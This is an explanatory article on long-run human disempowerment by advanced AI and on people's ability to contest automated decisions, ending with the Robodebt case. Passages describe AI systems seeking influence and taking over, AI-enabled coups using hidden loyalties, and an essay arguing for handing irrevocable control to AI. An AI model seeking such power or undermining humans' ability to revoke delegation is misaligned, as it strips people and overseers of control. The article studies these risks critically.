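# Long-run human disempowerment and the loss of public contestability through advanced AI

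## How societies decide things together, and why AI might change who decides

Human disempowerment means that people in general lose the ability to influence collective decisions and command resources. A collective decision is one that binds or shapes a whole group, such as a law, a budget or a central bank's interest rate. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether this could happen over decades as firms, governments and households hand more of their work and judgment to machines. They are most concerned about cases that involve no AI rebellion or coup.

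People could also lose public contestability, the ability of those affected by a decision to learn of it, challenge it before someone who can change it, and get it changed if the challenge succeeds. Some researchers see these dangers as a distinct threat to humanity's whole future. Others think they reduce to a more familiar problem, either AI that pursues goals its makers never intended or power passing to a small group of people.

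### The ordinary ways of steering a decision

Suppose a city council has $40 million to spend on housing next year. It can build new flats, repair the old blocks it owns or subsidise private rents, but it cannot afford to do all three properly. The councillors formally make the decision by voting on a budget, but in practice many other people influence it.

Voting is the most obvious way for residents to influence the council, since they choose the councillors and can remove them. But it is imprecise, because elections come only every few years and each vote covers housing together with schools, roads and parking. Between elections, people also exert influence through what they buy and where they live. Builders put up more of what buyers will pay for. Households that cannot find a flat move to the next town and take their spending and taxes with them, a loss the city eventually notices. *Gradual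 Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists purchases among the ways people steer an economy, along with boycotts, strikes, donations and the choice of whom to work for.

Work matters because a budget item has no effect until somebody carries it out. The council needs surveyors, planners, roofers and caretakers. If the roofers strike, the repairs stop and the council has to negotiate. If the surveyors think the building programme is bad, the better ones find jobs elsewhere, and the council learns from that too.

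Suppose the council decides to demolish an estate without a legally required consultation. The tenants can sue, and a judge can quash the decision. One tenant with a good case can win even if most of the city supports the council. A protest has no legal force, and when one succeeds, it is because councillors fear bad publicity and losing votes.

The least visible channel is the discretion of officials. A housing officer has 900 repair requests and money for 300. Her instructions are to take urgent cases first, and she decides what "urgent" means for a family with a damp bedroom and an asthmatic child. She can tell her manager that the policy is failing, refuse an order she believes is unlawful, or call a journalist. Police officers, nurses, tax inspectors and clerks all have some discretion of this kind, and a government that wants to do something outrageous has to get them to carry it out.

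These forms of influence don't work equally well for everyone. Richer residents hire better lawyers, and tenants who work nights miss the public meeting. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that governments and markets broadly produce what people want, and they acknowledge that both have produced abhorrent results in the past. They draw attention to how much of people's influence exists because institutions need them. The council listens to roofers because it needs their work, and the housing officer has discretion only while the council needs someone to do that job.

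### Delegation, and what is new about AI

Delegation means letting an AI system make or prepare a decision that formally belongs to a person or body. The system makes the decision if the council lets it rank the 900 repair requests and send out the crews. It prepares the decision if it drafts several budgets and the councillors pick one. The law can stay the same, with the councillors still voting and somebody still signing.

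Cities relied on machines and formulas long before AI. Spreadsheets added up costs and points systems ordered housing waiting lists, but people chose the columns and decided how many points overcrowding was worth. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the calculator, which took over arithmetic but left people to understand when it applied and what the answer meant. Earlier machines, on their account, either made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and washing clothes, and people moved on to more complex work. AI systems can increasingly reason about which calculation to do as well as do it. Because they can take over judgment as well as labour, it is less clear what people would move on to.

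In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik describes giving up the comfortable view that machines would execute while people supplied judgment, taste and values. He gave a chatbot an invented crisis in 2027, a shortage of home care aides, and asked for options that the President's economic advisers could present. The chatbot produced a technical memo with federal matching grants, changes to Medicaid pay, a visa programme for caregivers and a fiscal accounting. It also added a political strategy for selling the programme, which Rodrik had not requested. This is one trial by one economist, and a good memo does not guarantee a good policy. Still, people had expected to keep doing work like deciding how to win support for a policy themselves.

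AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have improved quickly over the past year at completing whole pieces of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the original briefs for 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's original work and acceptable to a reasonable client. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 the benchmark table in *Claude Fable 5.2*, published by the AI company Anthropic, listed 41.3% for its newest public model, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

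The projects are substantial (the median took a human 11.5 hours), but Mazeika and colleagues' index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, which make up much of a housing officer's day. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. So the leading systems can do a large minority of self-contained commissions but are not yet general substitutes for staff. Neither test bears directly on authority, because a council can refuse to delegate to a very capable system or delegate to a poor one.

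In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American institute RAND, argues that each handover to AI may make sense by itself, yet a very large number of them may leave nobody deciding. It might even feel like a relief. In the city, software saves time for the housing officer by ranking cases, for the planners by drafting documents, and for the lawyers by answering tenants' objections. Each use also removes a person who might have objected. Boudreaux describes how such changes could add up, but they may not, since a council that regrets a delegation can, at least early on, take it back.

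### How the idea developed

The fear of a slow loss of control is older than today's AI. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes "bangs" from "whimpers" among the ways humanity's future might go permanently wrong. Bangs are sudden disasters such as nuclear war, an engineered virus or a badly programmed superintelligence. In a whimper, civilisation continues and even advances, while the things people value gradually and irreversibly disappear. Bostrom was thinking mainly of evolution among the technologically enhanced beings that humans might become, where selection could favour traits that help them spread at the expense of everything we care about. He thought this might take a long time, but that near-term choices could determine whether it started.

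In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano moved the "whimper", a gradual loss of human control, much closer to the present. He started from the difference between what people can measure and what they want. Machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error on data, is very good at goals that can be scored quickly. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade a voter than to help him work out how he ought to vote. At first, people notice when the score and the goal diverge, and they fix the score. As the systems grow more complicated, fixing the scores becomes too hard for unaided humans, so machines do that too, and they are again optimized for something measurable. A city that told its software to cut housing complaints could end up with few complaints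 because tenants could no longer find the complaint form.

Christiano did not expect a moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. He thought people really would be getting richer for a while, and that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or other familiar abuses. He also described AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and leaders who one day find that they no longer control what their institutions do, even though they are still nominally in charge.

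In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published *TASRA*, a taxonomy of society-wide AI risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has written about "accumulative" AI risk, which builds up through many smaller disruptions. The reading list in *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the subject by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes both, along with Christiano's essay.

The name "gradual disempowerment" comes from a January 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which makes six linked claims, starting with institutions' dependence on people and ending with a permanent loss of human influence. A conference version appeared that July as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Christiano's story described what happens if researchers fail to make AI do what people intend, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that succeeding would not be enough. Aligned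 AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its developer or user wants, could still displace people from the economy, culture and the state, because each developer and user would be acting on ordinary incentives. Much of the later disagreement is about whether this is a separate problem from alignment.

By October 2026 the idea had reached general audiences. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, explained it through an imaginary hammer manufacturer that reluctantly dismisses its workers because a competitor has bought robots. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks the abilities of robots, told the reporter that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". People inside the industry discuss it too. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, an OpenAI employee writes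 that the end of human primacy is the picture of the institutional future he hears most often, though usually in whispers. This is one well-placed observer's impression, with no survey behind it.

### Existential and civilisational risk

Kulveit and colleagues call the end point an existential catastrophe, a phrase most people would reserve for extinction. The wider usage comes from Bostrom, who graded risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly they affect each person) and probability. He classed intensity as either endurable or terminal. Victims of an endurable disaster can recover or find ways to cope, while a terminal disaster either kills them or severely and permanently limits their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Terminal disasters include death or a lifetime in prison for a single person, and genocide or permanent enslavement for a people.

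An existential risk, in this scheme, is both global and terminal, meaning its outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's examples show why permanence matters. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would count as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could recover. A world government that halted progress and had surveillance good enough to defeat every uprising might count as existential, even if its subjects lived out their natural lives.

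A loss of influence over collective decisions can qualify on the same reasoning. We think a life sentence takes away most of what a prisoner might have done, even if he is warm, fed and healthy. If humanity could no longer choose its laws, economy or aims, and could not regain that choice, its future would depend on whatever the systems in charge happened to produce. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might also die, since those who cannot command resources may eventually be unable to secure food and shelter.

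The analogy is weak in one respect, because a prison is unpleasant and a disempowered future might not be. 80,000 Hours lists among the objections that a disempowered humanity could have a future as good as the alternatives, or nearly so. People might flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems manage on their behalf, or might one day knowingly decide to leave the future to AI systems they regard as worthy descendants. 80,000 Hours fears instead a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse. People who think that only wellbeing matters may see no catastrophe in the well-managed society, but those who value self-government for its own sake will see one, as will those who doubt that the management would stay benevolent once nobody could correct it.

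Other critics object that Bostrom's category is too narrow. *Calamity Theory*, a book on the idea of existential risk, argues in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that he set the bar needlessly high, so that planetary-scale violence and mass suffering fall into a lesser class as long as some people survive and recover. The looser term "civilisational risk" partly meets this complaint. It has no agreed definition, but writers generally use it for dangers to the institutions and shared life of whole societies, whether or not the damage is permanent. Chooi called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem", meaning that solving it would take an effort from the whole of society. If AI systems ran the world's governments for a century and people then won back control, the episode would be a civilisational disaster, but Bostrom's definition would class it as endurable.

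## Human disempowerment: what would be lost, and by whom

People would lose something under AI rule even if they later ended it, so a useful definition separates the loss of influence from its permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent human disempowerment as one of three existential endpoints, alongside extinction and irreparable collapse. Humanity is permanently disempowered when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are still numerous, healthy and rich.

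Sienicki and Sienicki give the loss and its permanence separate quantities. They write H(t) for the strength of human influence at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Suppose some AI process F is under way, such as the steady transfer of a government's work to software, and let E be the event that people permanently lose their influence. Then

Q = P(not E | F), and so P(E | F) = 1 − Q.

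Q is the chance that people keep their influence or get it back. Q can be high when H is low, and low when H is high. A government that handed everything to AI for a one-year emergency, with the old staff on paid leave and a fixed date for their return, would have a low H and a high Q. A society with lively elections that had come to depend on systems nobody could replace might have a high H today and a low Q. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and H does not show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has a modest say or that a few people have a very large one.

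The framework also shows how easily an estimate of existential risk can omit gradual disempowerment. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and X any existential outcome. Then P(X) = P(X and C) + P(X and not C). Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second term, because people could lose their influence without any catastrophe. Anyone who estimates only the risk from catastrophes implicitly sets that term to zero.

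Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people keep their influence as long as they can use suitable institutions to shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the terms on which AI operates, even if they don't supervise every action. Delegation alone therefore doesn't prove disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to show, with separate evidence for each step, that authority passes to AI, that human influence then erodes, and that realistic ways to regain it disappear. A survey of how many councils let software rank repair requests would provide evidence only about the first step.

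### Relative and absolute losses

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. A relative loss can become an absolute one for scarce goods. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while human incomes only double, and AI-run firms take the rest. People who once received all the income now receive a fifth of it. They can buy twice as many shoes, but they will usually be outbid for land, energy and lobbyists. If the price of land rises fivefold, their doubled income buys less than half the land it used to.

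For culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of Indigenous cultures that flourish inside modern states but have little effect on where those states go. A language can gain speakers, schools and a literature while a parliament elected by other people decides whether a mine opens upstream. The comparison usefully separates living well from having a say in the future, but it is a weaker guide to how the loss would happen or how long it would last. Many Indigenous peoples became marginal through conquest and the seizure of their land, which gradual disempowerment does not require. They have also won some things back by appealing to courts, voters and other people's consciences, and people in an AI-run society might have nobody to appeal to.

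Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of absolute disempowerment in culture. In one, culture changes too fast for people to understand it or take a meaningful part in it. In the other, AI-made content far more potent than today's social media exploits human weaknesses so reliably that it overrides people's judgment. A well-fed population could be in either condition, so "absolute" has a broader meaning here than in the economy.

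### Neighbouring dangers

Several other dangers resemble human disempowerment and often appear in the same discussions. They differ in who loses, who gains and whether anyone intends the outcome.

| Danger | Who loses | Who gains | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual human disempowerment | People in general, in the end including leaders and owners | AI systems and the institutions that run on them, or nobody in particular | Nobody needs to |
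| AI takeover | Humanity | AI systems | The AI systems seek power; people do not intend to give it up |
| AI-enabled coup | Everyone outside a small group | The group, or one person | Yes, the plotters |
| Power concentration without a coup | Most people | A few owners, executives or officials | Partly: they seek wealth or advantage, and may or may not want to exclude others |
| Mass unemployment | Workers, who lose wages and bargaining power | Owners of capital, and customers if prices fall | Employers intend to cut costs |
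| Over-reliance on a chatbot | One user | Often nobody; sometimes the company that sells it | Usually not |

Takeover is the most familiar of these from fiction. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines it as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He distinguishes three possible harms to people. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation takes away their ability to find food and shelter, form relationships and build good lives. Disenfranchisement removes humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation, and comes closest to human disempowerment in the sense used here. Bales mentions but sets aside a slower route to a similar result, in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or steer. He finds that even in a takeover, the most radical losses would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and he calls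 the case for expecting that speculative.

Bales also explains why AI can gain power without people losing anything. Power over someone requires a person who is subject to it, but the power to do things does not. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients benefit too. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption may be enough. If automated traders wrecked a currency, the government would lose control of prices, but no machine would have gained that control. So evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable or richer does not settle whether people are losing influence.

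In an AI-enabled coup, people use AI to seize power. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, clerks and workers who might refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could remove that dependence. Leaders could staff an army or ministry with AI systems loyal only to them, build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the best strategic and hacking abilities for themselves. A coup is deliberate and illegitimate, and it can succeed with aligned AI, because an AI that reliably obeys its user would also obey a plotter. If the plotter is wrong about the AI systems' loyalty, those systems may later take power themselves.

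Power can also concentrate without a coup. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call power concentration "extreme" only when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower a majority, and the arrangement then becomes too entrenched for meaningful challenge. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes two routes to it besides outright power grabs. Some firms or countries might become rich enough to influence or bypass existing institutions, and most people might lose the ability to understand events well enough to organise. The second could be deliberate or accidental. An AI adviser might favour the company that built it because somebody designed it to, or because nobody considered how its training would skew its answers.

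An ordinary citizen might not notice the difference between rule by a few people and rule by nobody, but it affects what anyone can do about their loss of power. Where a few people hold power, humanity as a whole has not lost control, and there is still someone to tax, sue, persuade or overthrow, at least in principle. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could extend to the powerful, without any deliberate power grab, while critics think a small elite would keep control.

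Unemployment is a possible cause of disempowerment but is distinct from it, since a person without work can still vote, sue and march. Having a job also does not guarantee a say in how society is run. Bales observes that AI systems could direct human labour by becoming wealthy and hiring people, so a society under AI rule might have full employment.

Over-reliance on a chatbot is smaller still. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, uses "situational disempowerment" for cases where a single exchange distorts a user's picture of reality, or leads the user to make judgments and take actions that are not authentically their own. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and the conversation pushes them towards one side without their noticing. One resident influenced this way does not change the town's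 institutions. If the same assistant pushed most residents the same way, the vote on the forest would change and the harm would become collective. Bales distinguishes this kind of influence over beliefs from disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues.

### Four test cases

Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides what it collects or how to spend the money. His loss of power was not human disempowerment, because the power went to ministers, Parliament and eventually voters. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to somebody, and here most people gained what the king lost. But his position does show what disempowerment might look like from inside. Laws are still issued in his name, and a stranger reading them might think he governed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that formal authority could outlast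 effective influence in the same way, and the electorate might be the next figurehead. The monarchy's history is a poor model for a loss of power that goes unnoticed, though, because the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688 made the loss obvious to English kings.

Suppose a kind and competent guardian chooses a grown man's house, meals and holidays, and the man is content. His disempowerment is relative, because his needs are met but he makes none of the decisions. (Kulveit and colleagues use the blunter image of cattle.) Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. The ward has the opposite problem, since he is reliably fed but doesn't choose his meals. Whether his loss is permanent depends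 on whether the guardianship can end. Children grow up, and an adult may be able to ask a court to end the arrangement. A whole society in the ward's position with no court to go to would meet Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, even if it were well cared for.

When a country lets its central bank set interest rates, its voters cannot overrule next month's rate, even though it affects their mortgages. Few would call the country disempowered. Its legislature wrote the bank's mandate and can rewrite it, and citizens have other ways to challenge the bank. In terms of Chin and colleagues' distinction between levels of control, the country gives up a low-level choice, the interest rate, to serve a higher-level aim that it still sets, such as stable prices. Replacing the bank's committee with an AI system would not change this judgment as long as legislators could still change the mandate and somebody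 could run monetary policy without the system. The judgment would change if legislators kept their legal power but nobody understood enough to use it.

The hardest case is a people who freely follow excellent AI advice. Their advisers are truthful, elections continue, and over the years almost everybody comes to follow the advice because it keeps turning out better than their own ideas. Whether these people have lost influence depends on what would happen if they changed their minds. If a majority rejected the advice on pensions and pensions then changed, they would have kept their influence without using it. If they had forgotten how to judge a pension scheme, so that they could no longer really refuse the advice, they would have lost it. Chin and colleagues' full definition of control also requires that the goals people set are not a foregone conclusion, which makes this society a borderline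 case. Nobody could tell by watching it on an ordinary day whether its people were still in control.

### Is handing over bad in itself?

People with excellent AI advisers might wonder why they should keep the final say. Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as a loss, but one objection is that it might be a gain if the AI is aligned. People are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent. If AI served their interests better than they could themselves, handing over decisions would give them more of what they want, and refusing might be a grave mistake.

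The fullest recent defence of this view is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). It proposes handing control to AIs that would reflect on moral questions, revise their values in response to arguments and pursue what is right even where that departed from current opinion, which is much more than alignment usually means. Bentham's Bulldog expects these systems to be more virtuous and far more intelligent than people, and quick enough for the decisions that very fast technological progress would require. One way to hand over control would be to grant political rights to digital minds, which might then outnumber and outvote humans.

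The claim that refusal would be a grave mistake depends on some large guesses. Bentham's Bulldog supposes that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. An unguided future, the likely result of leaving people in charge, would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best possible value. Much of the loss would come from moral errors, such as ignoring the suffering of digital minds that could vastly outnumber people. Nobody can check these fractions, and a reader who finds them far too low will think refusal is a smaller mistake.

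Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about disenfranchisement partly with analogies. Citizens elect representatives instead of deciding everything themselves, children may not vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. On this view, democratic participation is plausibly valuable only for the decisions it produces. The first two analogies are weaker than they seem, because voters can remove their representatives and children grow up to be voters. The essay sets six conditions for handing decisions to AI, none of which requires that people be able to take the decisions back: evidence of alignment, philosophical aptitude, coherent preferences, great intelligence, a record of good decisions in smaller matters, and the AI's willingness to keep revising its values.

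The other side cares most about that power. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom domination requires only the ability to control someone illegitimately, whether or not anyone uses it, so a slave with a gentle master is still dominated. As an example of power without domination, Bales borrows the case of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its good. Excellent advisers resemble the coach as long as people can dismiss them, but are closer to the gentle master once nobody can, even if their decisions stay the same. Bales takes no side on Pettit's view. 80,000 Hours notes more cautiously that, on some philosophical views, justice and political empowerment are valuable in themselves, so even a benevolent dictatorship would make the future worse.

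Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, reaches a related position from political theory, setting out conditions that any authority held by a superintelligence would have to meet, including legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction and non-domination. Since each is necessary, excellent results could not make up for the lack of one. Rost also argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Voters can judge a finance minister's explanations to some degree, but it is much less clear how well they could judge those of a system that understood the economy, and the voters themselves, far better than any human could.

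Suppose a country's citizens have excellent advisers but vote down a vaccination programme, and 40,000 of them die, as the advisers predicted. Those who value self-government for its own sake must either say that the citizens were entitled to that choice or name a number of deaths above which they weren't. If they name one, they accept that self-government can be outweighed, and the remaining disagreement is about how much it matters. They also have to say whose self-government they mean. One citizen among a hundred million almost never decides anything, so the value must lie in belonging to a body that governs itself. If some digital minds turn out to matter morally, keeping them out of that body would be disenfranchisement too.

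Those who judge only by results must accept that people would lose nothing of value if a wise dictator, human or artificial, ended elections and governed as well as an elected government would. They also need a way to know that the results are good. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that people could tell a real moral discovery from something the AI merely approves of by asking the AI, once tests have shown that it is good at philosophy. People trust doctors on much the same basis, but they can see whether patients recover. There is no comparable record for moral claims that most people find strange.

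Both sides could accept AI advice and revocable delegation for a long time, but they disagree about giving up the power to revoke that delegation. If people refuse a handover by mistake, they can correct this later, though they will have made some worse decisions in the meantime, whereas a permanent handover to the wrong AI may be impossible to correct. That favours waiting, unless people would make irreversible mistakes while they waited, as Bentham's Bulldog fears they would in a period of very rapid change.

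## Public contestability: being able to challenge a decision and change it

The public can keep the power to take back authority it has delegated and still be unable to correct an individual bad decision made under that authority. Legislators may be free to close a housing department, but that does not help a tenant whose repair request the department has wrongly put at the bottom of its list. She needs public contestability, the ability to challenge that decision and get it changed.

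The tenant needs several things before she can challenge a decision and change it. She has to know that a person or program made a decision. If software ranks the requests, she sees only a long wait, which looks the same whether or not the ranking is fair. She also needs reasons that she can assess. She can't assess a priority score of 41, but if the council explains that its records show no children in the flat, she can reply that her son lives there and has asthma. She needs standing (a recognised right to complain) and a forum (a person or body that has to hear the complaint). The forum must also be able to reverse the decision, preferably soon enough to help her this winter.

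Losses at each step add up. Suppose the software misranks requests from 1,000 tenants. Of these, 600 realise that something is wrong, 300 get usable reasons, 100 find the time and confidence to appeal, and 80 win. The appeals panel has corrected four in five of the errors that reached it, but 920 remain. The successful appeals help those 920 tenants only if the council uses them to find the fault in the ranking. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which describes contestation as "a credible second look", therefore proposes a duty to respond to substantial points and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed.

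### Pettit's doorkeeper

Pettit explains why the tenant should care about this even if the council treats her well. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he compares three accounts of free choice to defend the idea behind the case of the gentle master, that a power nobody uses can still make someone unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle makes you unfree only if it blocks the option you want, which has the odd result that a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin avoided this by requiring that every door be open, including those you don't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door whenever he liked. Even if he never does, you choose as you wish only because he lets you. Pettit calls this standby control.

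The state raises the same problem. Laws can protect people from domination by employers, spouses and companies, but a state strong enough to enforce those laws can dominate people itself. Pettit argues that citizens must therefore share equally in controlling it. Since no law pleases everyone, he offers a "tough-luck test" for whether they do. People should have reason to think that a decision went against them through bad luck, and not because of a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. The tenant could more easily accept that other families' repairs were more urgent than hers if someone could tell her how the council had compared them.

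According to Pettit, citizens need three kinds of control. Disciplinary control limits what officials can do, through the rule of law, checks and balances, entrenched rights, and a requirement to justify measures by considerations that every side regards as relevant. Selectional control covers who holds office. Contestatory control, the closest of the three to public contestability, requires freedom to speak and associate, information about the government's performance, and ways to challenge the government "in the courts, the media and the streets". It relies on many bodies outside government, such as independent newspapers and campaigning organisations, and some inside it, such as a statistics bureau.

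Elections therefore have a smaller place in his theory than in most people's idea of democracy. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) points out that "democracy" took on its purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century, whereas the Greek original meant a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power. In a lecture, Pettit (2024) urged people to count all the ways in which citizens control their government and not to give elections special status. He would rather have judges and the people who set interest rates appointed under transparent procedures, because elections would tempt them to please particular groups. He values elections partly for a side effect, since sincere candidates and voters have to defend the freedoms of information and association that every kind of control needs.

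Contestation alone would not be enough. Someone who can only contest decisions is responding to what others have framed, and she may win every appeal without ever having agenda control, the power to put forward proposals of her own. Pettit also allows citizens to amend the framework, for example by a referendum that requires a supermajority, and to challenge a corrupt framework by extra-constitutional and ideally peaceful means. Contestability is the part of human influence over collective decisions that a single person can use without first persuading a majority.

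### Voting, transparency, oversight and accountability

Voters in an election judge a government's whole record at once, while a challenge contests one decision, and the challenger can win even if nobody else cares. For example, the government that ran Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients unlawful debt notices, won re-election in May 2019 but abandoned the scheme's central method six months later under pressure from lawsuits.

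To challenge a decision, people need both transparency about how it was made and a way to act on what they learn. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, provided that they received warnings about its limits. The defendant had a lawyer, standing and an appeal to the state's highest court. But the developer treated the formula as a trade secret, so the defendant could not show that it had weighed his case wrongly.

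An institution could have excellent human oversight and still give people no way to contest its decisions. Under human oversight, someone inside the institution checks the machine. A housing officer who reviews the software's ranking every morning may catch mistakes that no tenant would notice, which is valuable when people do not know that a decision has been made. However, she works for the council, the tenant may never learn her name, and she has no duty to hear the tenant's side.

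Accountability concerns the conduct of whoever made the decision. The political scientist Mark Bovens divides it into information, debate and judgment: a forum learns what an official did, questions the official, and can impose consequences. Under the rating scale in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), accountability is strong only when all three operate, with an independent forum and a record of enforcement, and it fails when any of them is missing. An inquiry into damp housing can end a minister's career without getting a tenant's flat repaired, and a tenant can win an appeal without anyone having to answer for the mistake.

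### The rights people have now

European law has the oldest of the main rights against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

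Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so an organisation can try to escape it by having an employee approve each result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court ruled under a neighbouring article that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The European Commission has since proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed.

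Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These include systems used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. The organisation that made the decision must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not itself provide an appeal. It formally applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for these uses. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, when it takes effect in practice depends on the timetable for those rules.

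In the United States, the federal right to challenge a decision based on AI comes from an instruction to officials, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give people affected by high-impact AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and may use existing appeals procedures. They had a year to adopt this and other safeguards or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind private insurers or state benefit offices. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that was about a year old, and a later administration could replace it as quickly.

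All these rights apply to one person's case. A city budget drafted by software affects everyone a little and may affect nobody "significantly", so the most collective decisions are the least likely to give anyone a right to an explanation. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues make a related criticism of the AI Act and similar frameworks in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026. They credit these frameworks with requiring records and procedures for individual high-risk uses, but find few tools in them for assessing damage to whole institutions.

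### Robodebt

In July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. Staff had long compared fortnightly earnings with the annual figures and looked into discrepancies, asking employers for pay records where necessary. Under Robodebt, software made the comparison and sent the letters. If it received no better evidence, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

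Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June. The scheme averaged her income over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, and she received a debt notice. To avoid the debt, recipients had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the scheme left recipients to prove that it did not. At the scheme's height, the department started about 20,000 of these reviews a week, roughly as many as it had previously done in a year.

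In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the government's social services department advised that averaging of this kind would not be lawful without new legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat part-time on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The government did not appeal. It cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases and kept the scheme. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other recipients could not read them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, also reported on the scheme in 2017, but concentrated on how it worked and did not resolve whether it was lawful.

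Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, then took the matter to the Federal Court. Its first client, a nurse called Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019, and the department reduced her debt to zero, which left the judge little to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, sued that June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told ministers that the method was unlawful. In November they announced that they would stop relying on averaging alone, and eight days later the court declared Amato's debt unlawful with the government's consent. The following May the government promised to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A class action brought further compensation, and in July 2023 a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on who was to blame.

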